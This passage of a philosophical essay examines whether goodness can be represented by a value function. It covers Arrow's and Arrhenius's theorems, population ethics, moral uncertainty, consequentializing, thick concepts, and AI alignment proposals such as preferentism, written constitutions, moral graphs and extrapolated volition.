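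Other ways of measuring the gains have their own problems. Asking how many years in a moderately good state are as good as one year in an excellent state assumes that extra years never become less valuable. Counting the smallest differences in pleasure that a person can notice assumes hedonism and implies that more sensitive people gain more from the same rise in income. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) conceded that Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse had found a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he still rejected Broome and Risse's defence of Harsanyi.

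### Arrow's theorem

Harsanyi's method uses gambles to find the size of each person's gains. The council might hope to manage with less, by asking everyone to rank the projects and combining the rankings. Arrow proved that this is impossible in general. If there are at least three options, no rule turns every possible set of individual rankings into a complete and transitive overall ranking while meeting three conditions:

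- **Pareto.** If everyone ranks x above y, x is above y overall.
- **No dictator.** There is nobody whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others prefer.
- **Independence.** The overall ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.

Independence is the main reason the conditions conflict. It means that when the council compares two projects, the rule may use only who prefers which. Under majority voting, this can produce a circular ranking. Suppose Ann ranks the clinic first, then the wall, then the library. Bob's order is wall, library, clinic, and Cara's is library, clinic, wall. Two of the three prefer the clinic to the wall, two prefer the wall to the library, and two prefer the library to the clinic. Arrow proved that any rule that avoids such circles and meets the other conditions makes one person a dictator.

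*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) uses an example from the economist David Pearce to show what information independence prevents the rule from using. Four of five kindergarten children prefer x to y because x gives each of them 1,001 toys and y gives each of them 1,000. The fifth prefers y because it would cure the child's fatal illness. Nobody who knew this would choose x, but the children's rankings of x and y don't include this information.

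The obstacle disappears if the rule can use the size of each person's gains and compare them between people. Adding up wellbeing gives a complete and transitive ranking, obeys the Pareto condition and has no dictator. It also compares x with y using only how well off people are in x and in y. In the kindergarten example, it weighs four extra toys against a life.

Peitler and Schlag try to avoid the problem by starting from preferences among gambles. They scale each person's utility from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best and add the results, which requires either weakening independence or letting the overall ranking depend on which options are available. If only x and y set the scale, each of the four children gives x a 1 and y a 0, the fifth does the opposite, and x wins by four to one. If the scale also covers possible outcomes in which the other children die, one toy hardly changes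 anyone's score, and y wins. Both versions treat the distance from worst to best as equal for everyone, which is itself a comparison between people, and a doubtful one when some have much more to lose than others.

### Adding people

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the same people exist whatever happens. But a flood wall saves people who later have children who would not otherwise have existed. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, notes that economists who put a value on road safety almost never count the wellbeing of such descendants. He traces this to the intuition, expressed by the philosopher Jan Narveson, that we are in favour of making people happy but "neutral about making happy people".

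Derek Parfit's mere addition argument challenges this intuition. In *The Value of a Person* (1994), a symposium with the philosopher Adam Morton, Broome gives a version about parents who have one child and could have a second. A positive number means the child's life is good.

| Outcome | First child | Second child |
|---|---|---|
| One child | 5 | (does not exist) |
| Two children, unequal | 6 | 1 |
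| Two children, equal | 4 | 4 |

Having two children with unequal wellbeing seems better than having one child, because the first child gains and the second has a good life. Having two children with equal wellbeing seems better still, because total wellbeing is higher and equally shared. Together, these judgments imply that having two children at wellbeing level 4 is better than having one at level 5. But having two at level 4 is worse for the first child, and its only other effect is that another person exists.

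Parfit applied this reasoning to whole populations. Adding ten people at level 40 to ten people at level 100 harms nobody. Bringing all twenty to 75 then raises the total from 1,400 to 1,500. Repeating these two steps with suitable numbers leads to a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. By this reasoning, that population would be better than the original ten, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion.

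One could try to block the argument by counting only the people who exist in both outcomes being compared. One child is then better than two equal children, because 5 is more than 4, and the three judgements form a circle. Temkin would explain the circle by saying that different considerations matter in different comparisons. Broome gives another case, which this explanation does not fit. In the first outcome, Ann has 1 and Bob has 3. In the second, Ann exists alone and has 2. In the third, Ann has 3 and Cara has 1. Ann is the only person in both outcomes at each step, so each outcome should be better than the one before. But the first and third outcomes each contain one life at 1 and one at 3, so they must be equally good.

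Broome also asks what "neutral" could mean. If it means exactly as good as adding nobody, at most one level can be neutral, because adding a child at 1 and adding a child at 4 are not equally good. If neutral additions are instead incomparable with adding nobody, they cancel out harms. Suppose the first child is at 5. Adding a second at 1 would not be worse than having only the first, and two children at 4 are better than one at 5 and one at 1. Two children at 4 are therefore not worse than one at 5, although the first child has lost something and the addition was supposed to count for nothing. Broome calls this neutrality "greedy". Climate change will kill a great many people and also change how many people ever live, so on this view it would probably not be bad overall. He finds that absurd and gives up the intuition.

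### Total, average and critical level

Someone who gives up neutrality needs a function that puts a value on extra lives. The total function adds up everyone's wellbeing, and the average function divides that sum by the number of people. A critical-level function subtracts a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's wellbeing before adding, so a new life makes things better only if its wellbeing is above that level. The table uses a critical level of 5.

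| Population | Total | Average | Critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 950 |
| The ten, plus one person at −50 | 950 | 86.4 | 895 |
| The ten, plus 100 people at 3 | 1,300 | 11.8 | 750 |
| 1,010 people at 3 | 3,030 | 3 | −2,020 |

The total function ranks the 1,010 people at 3 highest, which is the Repugnant Conclusion. The other two functions avoid that ranking, but both rank adding one person in torment above adding a hundred people whose lives are worth living. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls this the Sadistic Conclusion. The critical-level function also does not fully avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, because 951 people at level 6 score 951, one more than the ten people at 100. Whether that is repugnant depends on how good a life at 6 is.

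In *Broome on Moral Goodness and Population Ethics*, Vallentyne says that Broome favours a positive but vague critical level. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) gives a newer argument for the total function, deriving it from weaker premises than Harsanyi's, together with some further axioms. One premise is that a gamble is better overall if it turns out better in every possible state of the world. Another compares gambles for people who are certain to exist, so the derivation requires no judgement about whether existing is better for someone than not existing. The argument is evidence that accepting the Repugnant Conclusion may be less implausible than rejecting the premises that lead to it.

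### Arrhenius's theorem

Perhaps a cleverer function would avoid all these results. Arrhenius proved several theorems that limit what any function can do, and Eckersley sets out one with four conditions, each of which holds other things being equal:

- **Quality.** There is some perfectly equal population with very high wellbeing that is at least as good as any population in which everyone's wellbeing is positive but very low.
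- **Inequality aversion.** Take any group at a high level and any two lower levels. There is some larger group at the lowest level such that it would be at least as good for everyone in both groups to be at the middle level.
- **Egalitarian dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal and has everyone better off than anyone in the other, it is better.
- **Dominance addition.** Making everyone better off and adding people with positive wellbeing does not make a population worse.

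No transitive betterness relation meets all four. Suppose the ten people at 100 are a population of the kind that Quality requires. Raising them to 101 and adding 1,000 people at 1 gives a mixed population. By inequality aversion, 1,010 people at 2 would be at least as good as this mixed population. (If a thousand extra people aren't enough for this, a larger number will be.) By egalitarian dominance, 1,010 people at 3 would be better still. But by Quality, the original ten are at least as good as 1,010 people at 3. By transitivity, they are then better than the mixed population, which dominance addition rules out.

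The theorem allows value functions for populations, but each one must violate at least one of the four conditions. The total function fails Quality, and the average and critical-level functions fail dominance addition. If betterness is transitive, at least one of the conditions is false, and anyone who finds all four compelling is mistaken about something. But people's judgements about the cases these conditions cover are also the main evidence of what they mean by a better population. If all four conditions are part of that meaning, no value function captures it.

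People make contradictory judgements about probability as well as ethics, but nobody infers that probabilities have no consistent structure. However, we can find out independently which judgement about probability to drop, for example by counting how often something happens. We have no comparable way to decide between Quality and dominance addition. Quality may be the weakest of the four, because it depends on judgements about populations too large for anyone to picture, and some philosophers reject it. This gives us reason to suspect a mistaken judgement but doesn't prove that there is one.

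Allowing some populations to be incomparable partly avoids the circle. The ten people at 100 could be incomparable with both the mixed population and the 1,010 people at 3. Dominance addition would then hold, since the mixed population would not be worse than the ten, but Quality would hold only in the weaker form that the ten are not worse than the 1,010. Eckersley proves that any such approach must leave at least two steps of the circle undecided, because if only one were undecided, the others would determine it by transitivity.

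### Infinitely many generations

All of these functions also assume a finite number of people. If generations never end, total wellbeing is infinite whether each generation has one unit or two. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) extends Harsanyi's approach to infinite populations, but its rule for combining people's scores is no longer a simple sum.

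The economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that there are complete and transitive rankings of infinite streams of wellbeing that are also impartial and Paretian. A ranking is impartial if swapping the wellbeing levels of two generations makes no difference, and Paretian if a stream is better whenever some generation is better off and none is worse off. Svensson's proof uses the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians infer that an object exists without describing it. William Zame in 2007 and Luc Lauwers in 2010 showed that any proof must use some form of this axiom, because such a ranking could be used to build a set that cannot be proved to exist without it. Nobody can therefore construct such a ranking explicitly. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra had also proved in 2003 that no value function that gives each stream a single number can represent such a ranking.

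A betterness relation over infinite streams could thus be complete, impartial and Paretian, but nobody could write it down. People who want a usable rule have to give something up, such as completeness. They could then count one stream as at least as good as another if, from some generation on, its running total is never lower. This rule is explicit, impartial and Paretian, but it cannot compare (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …) with (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …), because the stream with the higher running total changes every generation.

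They could instead give up impartiality and discount later wellbeing at a constant rate, which makes the totals finite as long as wellbeing stays within limits. Broome objects that, at any rate high enough to matter, the thousands of deaths in Caesar's Gallic Wars would be far worse than the millions in the Second World War. Most people who discount would discount only the future, but then the ranking of these two events would change as time passes.

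### Acting without knowing which function is right

Governments and hospitals cannot wait for these disputes to end. Riedener (2021) points out in *Uncertain Values* that waiting is itself a choice whose value is disputed. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any one of the disputed conclusions into a machine that makes important decisions about human lives. Training the machine on people's judgements would not help if the result was still a complete and transitive ranking, because the ranking would have to contradict some of those judgements.

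One of Eckersley's proposals is to give the machine probabilities for which of two outcomes is better. The machine could take the option most likely to be best if it led the runner-up by enough, and otherwise ask a person. The uncertainty has a lower limit, because every transitive ranking violates at least one step of a circle like Arrhenius's. The probabilities of violating each step therefore add up to at least 1, so in a circle of n steps, at least one step has a probability of 1/n or more of being violated. For a circle of four, that is 25 per cent.

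A rule that looks only at which option is probably better ignores how much is at stake. In Riedener's example, Raphael has one painkiller and can relieve either Martha's mild headache or the much greater pain of a donkey, Baldwin. He is unsure whether animal suffering matters as much as human suffering. Riedener defends maximising expected value, which means multiplying an option's value on each theory by that theory's probability and adding the results. Suppose Raphael gives a probability of 0.9 to a theory on which helping Martha is better by 1 unit, and 0.1 to a theory on which helping Baldwin is better by 20. The expected advantage is 0.9 for helping Martha and 2 for helping Baldwin, so he should help Baldwin.

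But a theory's numbers can be rescaled without changing what it implies about outcomes or gambles. If we divide the second theory's numbers by ten, the expected advantage of helping Baldwin falls to 0.2, and Raphael should help Martha. To choose between the scales, he would have to know how a unit of value on one theory compares with a unit on the other. Riedener lists several philosophers who doubt that such comparisons make sense, including Edward Gracely, who calls them "essentially meaningless", and Broome, who thinks we cannot take a sensible average for most pairs of theories.

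The choice of scale matters a great deal when comparing populations. Suppose someone is 99 per cent confident in the average function and 1 per cent confident in the total function, and uses the numbers from both without rescaling them. The ten people at 100 then have an expected value of 109, and 3,535 people at 3 have slightly more. Even a small probability for the total function is enough to bring back the Repugnant Conclusion, because totals grow with the population and averages do not. We cannot scale every theory from 0 to 1, as Peitler and Schlag do with people, because the total function has no best outcome if populations can always be larger. We could scale over only the available options, but then adding an option that nobody would choose could change which of the others was best.

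## What does a ranking of outcomes leave out?

Riedener's approach to moral uncertainty represents each moral theory as a set of numbers assigned to outcomes. *Accounting for Context* (2026) objects that these numbers leave out how and why a theory supports its verdicts. Other critics say that numbers leave out how goods interact, how it matters who acts, and what words such as "cruel" mean. These complaints count against some value functions and some uses of them, but it is less clear that any complaint shows that no value function exists.

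### Goods that interact

Moore held that the value of a whole isn't always the sum of the values its parts would have alone. He thought that awareness by itself has little value, and that a beautiful object nobody sees also has little, but that awareness of a beautiful object has a great deal. He called such wholes organic unities.

*Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* gives a clearer case from the philosopher W. D. Ross. There are two people, one good and one bad, and one of them is happy while the other is unhappy. Ross thought it better for the good person to be the happy one. Suppose that virtue is worth 10, vice −10, happiness 5 and unhappiness −5.

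| Outcome | Sum of the parts | Adjustment for desert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good person happy, bad person unhappy | 0 | +6 | 6 |
| Good person unhappy, bad person happy | 0 | −6 | −6 |

Both outcomes contain the same virtue, vice, happiness and unhappiness, so adding up the values of these four parts gives equal totals whatever numbers we choose, and can't rank the outcomes as Ross does. A function that gives a number to each whole outcome can rank them his way. The last column does this by adding 3 for each person whose happiness matches their character and subtracting 3 for each person whose doesn't. In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) advises anyone who wants to maximise the good to ask how good the whole world would be, and not to assume that the values of its parts add up.

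Someone who thinks an outcome's value is the sum of its parts' values can also count "a good person is happy" as a single part. They need a rule about what to count anyway, to avoid counting the same good more than once. If three independent goods are worth 10, 20 and 30, the whole is worth 60, but the three possible pairs are worth 30, 40 and 50, and adding those as well would give 180. The philosopher Fred Feldman proposes adding only items whose value no further combination can change. This can always preserve addition, because the whole outcome can be the only item if necessary, but then there are no separate values to add.

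Organic unities are a bigger problem for Harsanyi's sum of people's scores. His theorem allows interactions that affect how good a life is for the person living it, so it is compatible with John Stuart Mill's view that reading poetry adds value only if the reader enjoys it. But it conflicts with some views about desert, or what people deserve. If a vicious person's happiness is bad enough overall, making him happy can be better for him and worse for nobody, yet still worse overall. Harsanyi's Pareto principle rules this out. Someone who holds such a view has to reject the principle, but can keep a value function.

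### Does it matter who acts?

Suppose that unless you kill one innocent person, somebody else will kill two. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out that a function which simply counts violations of rights as bad would assign a higher value to the outcome in which you kill the one. He thought that rights instead limit what each of us may do in pursuit of any goal. Hurka describes a related view, on which the value of life gives us a duty not to destroy it that is separate from, and stronger than, the duty to promote it.

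One reply, which also applied to Foot's driver, is that the ranking is correct but doesn't settle what to do. Some consequentialists instead look for a ranking on which the best outcome always results from the act that common morality permits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains that they can do this because an act's outcome includes everything that would be true if someone performed it, including the act itself. A broken promise can therefore make an outcome worse even if it has no bad effects.

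This is not enough when breaking one promise would prevent two others from being broken. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe can keep Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Under common morality, he should not, although two broken promises are worse than one. Consequentialists can get this result by giving each person a separate ranking. In the table, the impartial function subtracts 1 for every broken promise, while Abe's and Bert's functions each subtract 3 for that person's own broken promise and 1 for anyone else's.

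| Outcome | Impartial | Abe's | Bert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abe breaks his promise, Bert and Carl keep theirs | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Abe keeps his promise, Bert and Carl break theirs | −2 | −2 | −4 |

According to Abe's function, he should keep his promise. The usual justification is that he has a special responsibility for his own promises, which a bystander doesn't share. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes a version of a theory that forbids lying absolutely, in which each agent gives infinite disvalue to her own lies. Taken literally, this makes a one-in-a-million risk of lying as bad as a certain lie, since both have an expected value of minus infinity.

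*A function for each agent.* Abe's and Bert's functions rank the outcomes differently, even though Abe and Bert can agree that it would be better if only one promise were broken. The philosopher Mark Schroeder objects that "better relative to Abe" is a theorist's notion that nobody grasps before learning the theory. Hurka thinks the notion makes no sense if goodness is a simple property, since an outcome either has the property or lacks it. It does make sense if the better outcome is the one it is fitting to prefer, because a father can fittingly care more about his own child's pain than about a stranger's.

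But the father can also admit that the stranger's pain is just as bad. So the impartial column seems closer to what people mean by a better outcome, while Abe's column is about what Abe should prefer or do.

Some philosophers deny that each agent needs a separate function. Dougherty's *Agent-neutral deontology* (2011) argues that a theory can contain prohibitions like these without giving each person a special concern with their own acts. Howard's *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* also tries to reconcile such prohibitions with value that is the same for everyone. The encyclopedia describes his proposal as distinguishing outcomes partly by how they appear to the agent. Everyone could then rank "I break my promise" below "two other people break theirs", which gives a single ranking, but of outcomes seen from someone's position in them. Brown considers a similar device and objects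 that many rankings would fit, because nobody ever has to choose between Abe's position in one outcome and Bert's in another. This objection is serious only if there must be exactly one thing that everyone ought to maximise.

We can consequentialise almost any moral theory in a nearly trivial way, by ranking the outcomes of permitted acts above those of forbidden ones. Someone unsure whether an act is right can't use this ranking to find out, because they would have to know the answer to construct it. We could also do the reverse and turn utilitarianism into a kind of Kantianism, by adding that an act respects humanity exactly when it maximises pleasure.

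Seth Lazar consequentialises his own theory anyway, to work out what it implies when the agent doesn't know all the facts. He takes the theory's verdicts in cases where the agent does know them, writes those verdicts as a ranking, and applies decision theory. This seems a fair use of a value function, and it doesn't require anyone to believe that the acts are right because of their place in the ranking.

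Brown shows that the method isn't completely trivial, because one ranking can't fit every theory. If there is a single complete ranking and the right acts are always those with the best outcomes, three conditions must hold. First, the same outcomes are right for everyone who faces the same options. Second, some option is always right, since a complete ranking of finitely many options has at least one at the top. Third, if one option is right and another wrong in one choice, the wrong one is never right in any choice that includes both. Nozick's view of rights violates the first condition. A theory violates the second if it allows cases where every available act breaks an absolute prohibition.

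A theory under which people need only do well enough violates the third condition. In Brown's example, an act is right if it produces at least 80 per cent as much wellbeing as every alternative.

| Situation | Wellbeing from each option | Right options |
|---|---|---|
| First | 120, 100, 80 | 120, 100 |
| Second | 100, 80, 60 | 100, 80 |

The option worth 80 is wrong in the first situation, where the option worth 100 is right, but both are right in the second. No single function to be maximised could explain both verdicts, because it would have to rank 80 both below 100 and level with it. But the theory does have a value function, total wellbeing, which it doesn't require anyone to maximise. Brown says that by "the good" he means whatever ought to be maximised, and that a defender of this theory must mean something else.

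Two rankings of outcomes can sometimes capture moral judgments that a single ranking cannot. Suppose you could take your last aspirin for a severe headache or give it to a stranger with a mild one. Taking it is better overall, but giving it away also seems permissible. The philosopher Theodore Sider proposed a theory that allows both. It ranks outcomes once by everyone's wellbeing and again by the wellbeing of everyone except the agent. In the encyclopedia's formulation, an act is wrong only if some alternative has a better outcome on both rankings. Giving the aspirin away is not wrong, because taking it is worse for others. Brown shows that no single ranking reproduces the theory's verdicts.

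### What is better, and why

Ross thought that if breaking a promise is bad, it is bad because it is wrong, whereas consequentialists explain the wrongness by the badness. Christopher Howard makes a similar point with a case in which the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. He thinks you must refuse because of the sixth person's worth, and that consequentialists have to appeal instead to your wish to keep your own hands clean. A reply in the encyclopedia is that the victim's worth may explain why you ought to prefer the outcome in which you don't kill, and that this preference being the right one explains why killing would be wrong. Both sides could accept the same numbers for your options, so the numbers don't settle which explanation is right.

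*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a ranking of outcomes leaves out why people rank them as they do. A ranking shows that someone puts a career before relationships, but not whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. It shows that one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse. It omits the arguments about truth-seeking and human dignity that each group would give, so a disagreement about reasons looks like a difference in taste.

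Critics are right that a ranking doesn't explain why one outcome is better than another, but it can still be accurate. A league table, for example, can be accurate without showing how the teams won. To refute the claim that a value function can represent which outcomes are better, critics would need to find two outcomes that the function puts in the wrong order.

A function over all possible outcomes would also reflect some of the reasons behind the ranking. Suppose two people both rank honest conversations above dishonest ones, one because honesty builds trust and the other because she values it for its own sake. They agree about ordinary cases, so they could not be told apart from their ordinary judgements. But if a lie to a dying stranger would not damage trust, only the second person still thinks honesty makes the outcome better, and their complete functions differ there. Edelman and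 colleagues concede that utility functions might encode reasons, but only by distinguishing an impractically large number of possible states. Their complaint is therefore a strong objection to specifying a function by collecting comparisons, because without the reasons nobody knows how to extend the collection to a new case.

Different explanations of an outcome's value can leave the ranking unchanged. According to Hurka, we can explain an organic unity either by adding value to the whole or by changing the value of a part. On the first account, a criminal's deserved pain might be worth −10 as pain and the justice of it 12, for a total of 2. On the second, the pain is itself good because it is deserved, and is worth 2. Hurka prefers the first account because it fits how a decent person reacts to deserved punishment, with satisfaction at the justice and sorrow at the pain. The second account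 would make simple pleasure the right response. A value function assigns the punishment a 2 on either account, so it doesn't show which response is right.

### Can a rule replace the word "cruel"?

A thick concept, such as cruelty or loyalty, both describes and evaluates. Someone who calls a remark cruel describes what the speaker did and also criticises it. The philosopher John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) and later papers that we should not expect a rule stated without such concepts to pick out the same cases.

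Suppose we define cruelty as causing pain for amusement. A friend who dares you to eat a raw chilli fits the definition but usually isn't cruel. A guard who throws away a prisoner's letters out of boredom is cruel even if not amused. We can revise the definition, but on McDowell's view we know which revisions to make only because we already understand what is objectionable about cruelty. Someone without that understanding could memorise every case so far and still not know how to classify the next one.

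Jonathan Dancy holds a related view about value in general. The features that make something good may be too open-ended to generalise about, and something good in one context may be bad in another. If so, no short list of adjustments like the one for desert would be enough.

Neither view rules out a value function. If a thing's value depends on its non-evaluative features, outcomes that share all those features are equally good, even if it is hard to say which features matter. If betterness is also complete and has the structure that numbers require, some function assigns the right number to every full description of an outcome. It would still be a function even if it were an endless list in which someone without our concepts would see no pattern.

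McDowell's argument is a more serious problem for specification. If he is right, formulas like Bentham's, built from quantities such as intensity and duration, will go wrong somewhere. But his argument doesn't rule out a formula that uses the word "cruel". Anyone who can recognise cruelty can follow the instruction "Subtract five for every cruel act", and a procedure could also ask such people to judge each case.

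One could object to McDowell's argument that some process we could describe without the word "cruel" must sort cruel acts from others, since children learn the word from a limited number of examples and their brains are physical. A machine-learning system that classified acts as well as people do would be an example, because the numbers inside it would form a rule that doesn't use the concept of cruelty. McDowell's defenders could reply that the system learned from labels supplied by people who had the concept, and that we would need the concept to check its answers to new cases. This is a good reply, but it replaces the claim that no such rule exists with the weaker claim that nobody could find the rule, or tell that it was the right one, without already understanding cruelty.

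### Preferences, texts and thick models

Most AI researchers have relied on people's preferences to try to avoid defining words like "cruel". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) called this approach preferentist in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. One preferentist thesis is that a machine serving one person should act to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible. They argued for modelling how people evaluate their options and weigh one value against another, rather than treating preferences as basic. Edelman and colleagues add that the usual repairs to preferentism bring in values from outside. For example, economists may disregard choices that people make because of an addiction, but they can't identify those choices from a ranking alone.

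In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common the approach is. They began with four influential papers on training AI systems with human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept 94 that were mainly about values. Two of the authors read each paper and answered a list of questions about it.

| Finding | Share of the 94 papers |
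|---|---|
| Do not define or describe values | 79% |
| Use preferences to stand for values | 82% |
| Use utility maximisation | 87% |
| Describe values thinly | 66% |
| Describe values thickly | 3% |

A thick description, in this sense, places values in the lives and society of the people who hold them. The last two figures are weak evidence, because pairs of readers agreed on whether a paper was thick or thin only 52.8 per cent of the time. They agreed on whether it relied on preferences or principles 85.5 per cent of the time. The sample is also biased towards preferentism, since every paper in it cites work on learning from human feedback. It includes nothing published after 2024.

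Smart and colleagues also argue that optimising for preferences commits researchers to seeing values as individual, static and "monist", meaning that one value explains all the others. That doesn't follow, because a single total can include any number of separate values, as Yudkowsky pointed out, and a function that scores whole courses of events can give weight to communities and to changes of mind. The criticism applies more fairly to systems in use, which may learn from a few people's choices at one time and treat the result as everybody's values.

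Another alternative is to write values down in ordinary language, as AI companies do in documents such as the constitutions Anthropic uses in training and OpenAI's Model Spec. Such a text can use thick concepts and leave the language model to interpret them, so McDowell's argument doesn't rule it out. Edelman and colleagues think it leaves too much to interpretation. Suppose the text includes the instruction "be helpful", and a student asks the model for the answers to a take-home exam. The model could give the answers so that the student passes, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. If the developers add "be safe" after an accident, they can't predict how the model will combine the two instructions. Members of the public who helped write one set of principles contributed "The AI should be fun", which is even harder to apply.

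These are good objections to slogans but less convincing ones to text in general, because a document can also include the reasons for its principles and rules for which one takes priority in a conflict. Edelman and colleagues themselves exempt the law, which is text with settled methods of interpretation.

They propose a family of methods called thick models of value. These constrain what can count as a value without fixing which values people should hold, as a grammar constrains sentences without determining what anyone says. A model might exclude things people want only as a means, require each value to come from a real moral situation, or accept a new value only if it improves on an old one.

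The most developed example comes from *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord et al., 2024), in which a language model interviewed a representative sample of Americans about difficult requests for advice. In one request, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks ChatGPT for help. The interviewer asked participants what they would pay attention to in choosing a good answer, rather than what ChatGPT should recommend. Some began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". On reflection, they paid attention to whether the girl could consult mentors with more life experience, or connect the choice to her own faith and conscience. The researchers wrote each such value on a card.

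Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another in that situation would become wiser. Where participants broadly agreed that the person would, the researchers drew an arrow from the first card to the second. They called the result a moral graph and used PageRank, an algorithm devised for ranking web pages, to find the winning values for each situation. They wanted to use these values to train a language model.

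PageRank gives a value a higher score when the values below it have more support. In an invented graph, people judge a mentor's advice wiser than either comfort or information, and the girl's own conscience wiser than a mentor's advice. In a simplified version of the algorithm, every value starts with 1 point and passes 85 per cent of its score along its arrow to the value judged wiser.

| Value | Points received | Score |
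|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 0 | 1 |
| Information | 0 | 1 |
| A mentor's advice | 0.85 + 0.85 | 2.7 |
| Her own conscience | 0.85 × 2.7 | 3.3 |

More arrows point to a mentor's advice than to conscience, but conscience ranks higher because people judged it wiser than the mentor's advice. A simple count of arrows would miss this. The method can still give odd results. If seven values pointed to the mentor's advice instead of two, it would score 6.95 and conscience about 6.91, so the mentor's advice would rank higher even though people agreed that conscience was wiser. If people's judgements about which value is wiser formed a circle among three values, all three would get equal scores, which would hide the disagreement. A thick model that ends in a ranking still has to combine judgements by some rule, so it can have the same problems as other rankings.

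Edelman and colleagues report that 89 per cent of participants agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. That is impressive for a topic like abortion, but it doesn't show that the winning values are wiser, because people can think a procedure fair and its result mistaken. It also doesn't show that the interviews uncovered values participants already had. A language model conducted the interviews and may have led people from scripture towards mentors and conscience. A believer could object that obeying scripture is one of her values, not a slogan that conceals one. If the method filters out her answer, it is less neutral about what people should value than its designers intend.

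Turning a list of winning values into a ranking of outcomes requires a further judgement, by a person or a model, about which reply to the girl best serves her conscience. That judgement again uses a thick concept. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples. They list as open questions whether moral graphs can work for larger and more diverse populations, and whether values collected this way can reliably guide a machine to act in ways its users would endorse.

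## Could goodness be the output of a definable function?

The moral graph is meant to collect values, not to explain what makes them good. A more ambitious theory does explain this, by holding that to call one outcome better than another is to talk about what we would conclude if we knew more, heard more arguments and understood ourselves better. The output of a procedure would then make judgements of better and worse true or false, which is what grounding requires.

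### Counting apples

Yudkowsky's *The Meaning of Right* (2008) tries to explain rightness by asking how a brain comes to label things "right". Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry on a website Yudkowsky helped create, sets out the theory more fully. Knowing more facts can change what a person asks for, as with Fred and the diamond. Hearing more arguments can also change it. Someone bent on revenge against a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilisation. So can self-knowledge. Someone who campaigns to ban green shoes, supposedly out of kindness, might stop on seeing how much of the motive was bitterness towards people who wear them.

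The theory involves an extrapolation procedure, E, which takes a mind and returns a value function, v. So E(m) = v, where m is our current mind.

Arbital compares v with counting. When six apples lie on a table, no apple carries a tag marked "6". There are six because counting is a logical function that gives 6 when applied to that table. People can miscount and later correct themselves, and there would be six apples even if nobody looked. Someone who often miscounts and doesn't know what a number is can still be sure that the number of apples isn't a paperclip.

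Goodness seems similar. An unequal division of a pie can be unfair even if nobody at the table notices, and we can learn that something we approved of is wrong. The philosopher William Frankena listed things that seem good in themselves, including life, health, pleasure and contentment. Any item on his list could be a mistake, but we are not so confused about goodness that making paperclips could turn out to be the only good thing. According to Arbital, this comparison works better than treating goodness as an irreducible extra property attached to events, since it is hard to see how brains could detect such a property or why anyone should care about it.

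It is harder to explain why changing our minds doesn't change what is good. Suppose a pill would make you think it right to murder children in secret. You shouldn't conclude that taking it would make the murders right. Yet the theory ties goodness to our minds, and a commenter on Arbital's entry concluded that the pill would change what is right. Arbital's answer is that your current mind determines which function your word "right" refers to. After the pill, you would have a different mind, m′, and E(m′) would be a different function, v′. But your question today is about v, which ranks the murders very low.

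By the same reasoning, someone who has taken the pill speaks truly, in their own sense, when they call the murders "right". The theory therefore has to distinguish the pill from ordinary moral learning. Otherwise nobody could correct an earlier view, because they would only be changing the subject. The theory can make this distinction if learning is a step that the extrapolation already includes. A good argument then takes you from m to a mind whose extrapolation is still v, so you and your earlier self are talking about the same thing, and your earlier self was wrong. The theory thus depends heavily on which changes of mind count as learning. Arbital excludes arguments that merely hack the brain, such as a rotating pattern of pixels that alters a viewer's beliefs, and would draw the line using standards that we endorse.

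This grounding is weaker than in a football league, where the points total makes a team the champion. The clinic is better than the fountain because of the people it treats, just as there are six apples because of what is on the table. The extrapolation only determines that "better" refers to a function that gives weight to treating the sick. It doesn't matter whether the clinic scores 4 or 100, because the score doesn't make it better.

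The theory can hold even if no moral argument could persuade every mind. A machine that maximises paperclips might know everything that v implies and still keep making paperclips. According to Arbital, this is not an error, because the machine was never trying to do what is right.

### Equilibrium, advisers and folk morality

Arbital traces the theory to several older ideas. Nelson Goodman and John Rawls held that we justify principles by adjusting them and our judgements about particular cases until the two fit, a state Rawls called reflective equilibrium. Extrapolation would carry this process much further than any living person could.

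Harsanyi and Peter Railton proposed ideal-adviser theories, which appeal to what a fully informed and rational version of a person would want. In Railton's 1986 example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him. This account covers only what is good for Lonnie, and Railton gave a separate account of moral rightness. Extrapolated volition has to cover more, because it also extrapolates what people want for others and for the world.

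In his moral functionalism, Frank Jackson treats "right" like a term in a scientific theory. People connect rightness with fairness, blame, promises and much else, and would revise some of these connections under criticism. For Jackson, rightness is whatever property best fits the connections they would keep.

### What "better" would have to mean

Moore argued that for any proposed definition of "good", we can still sensibly ask whether the thing it describes is good. If "good" simply meant "pleasant", asking whether pleasure is good would be as pointless as asking whether pleasure is pleasant. We can also sensibly ask whether what we would want after long reflection is good, so by Moore's argument, goodness must be something else.

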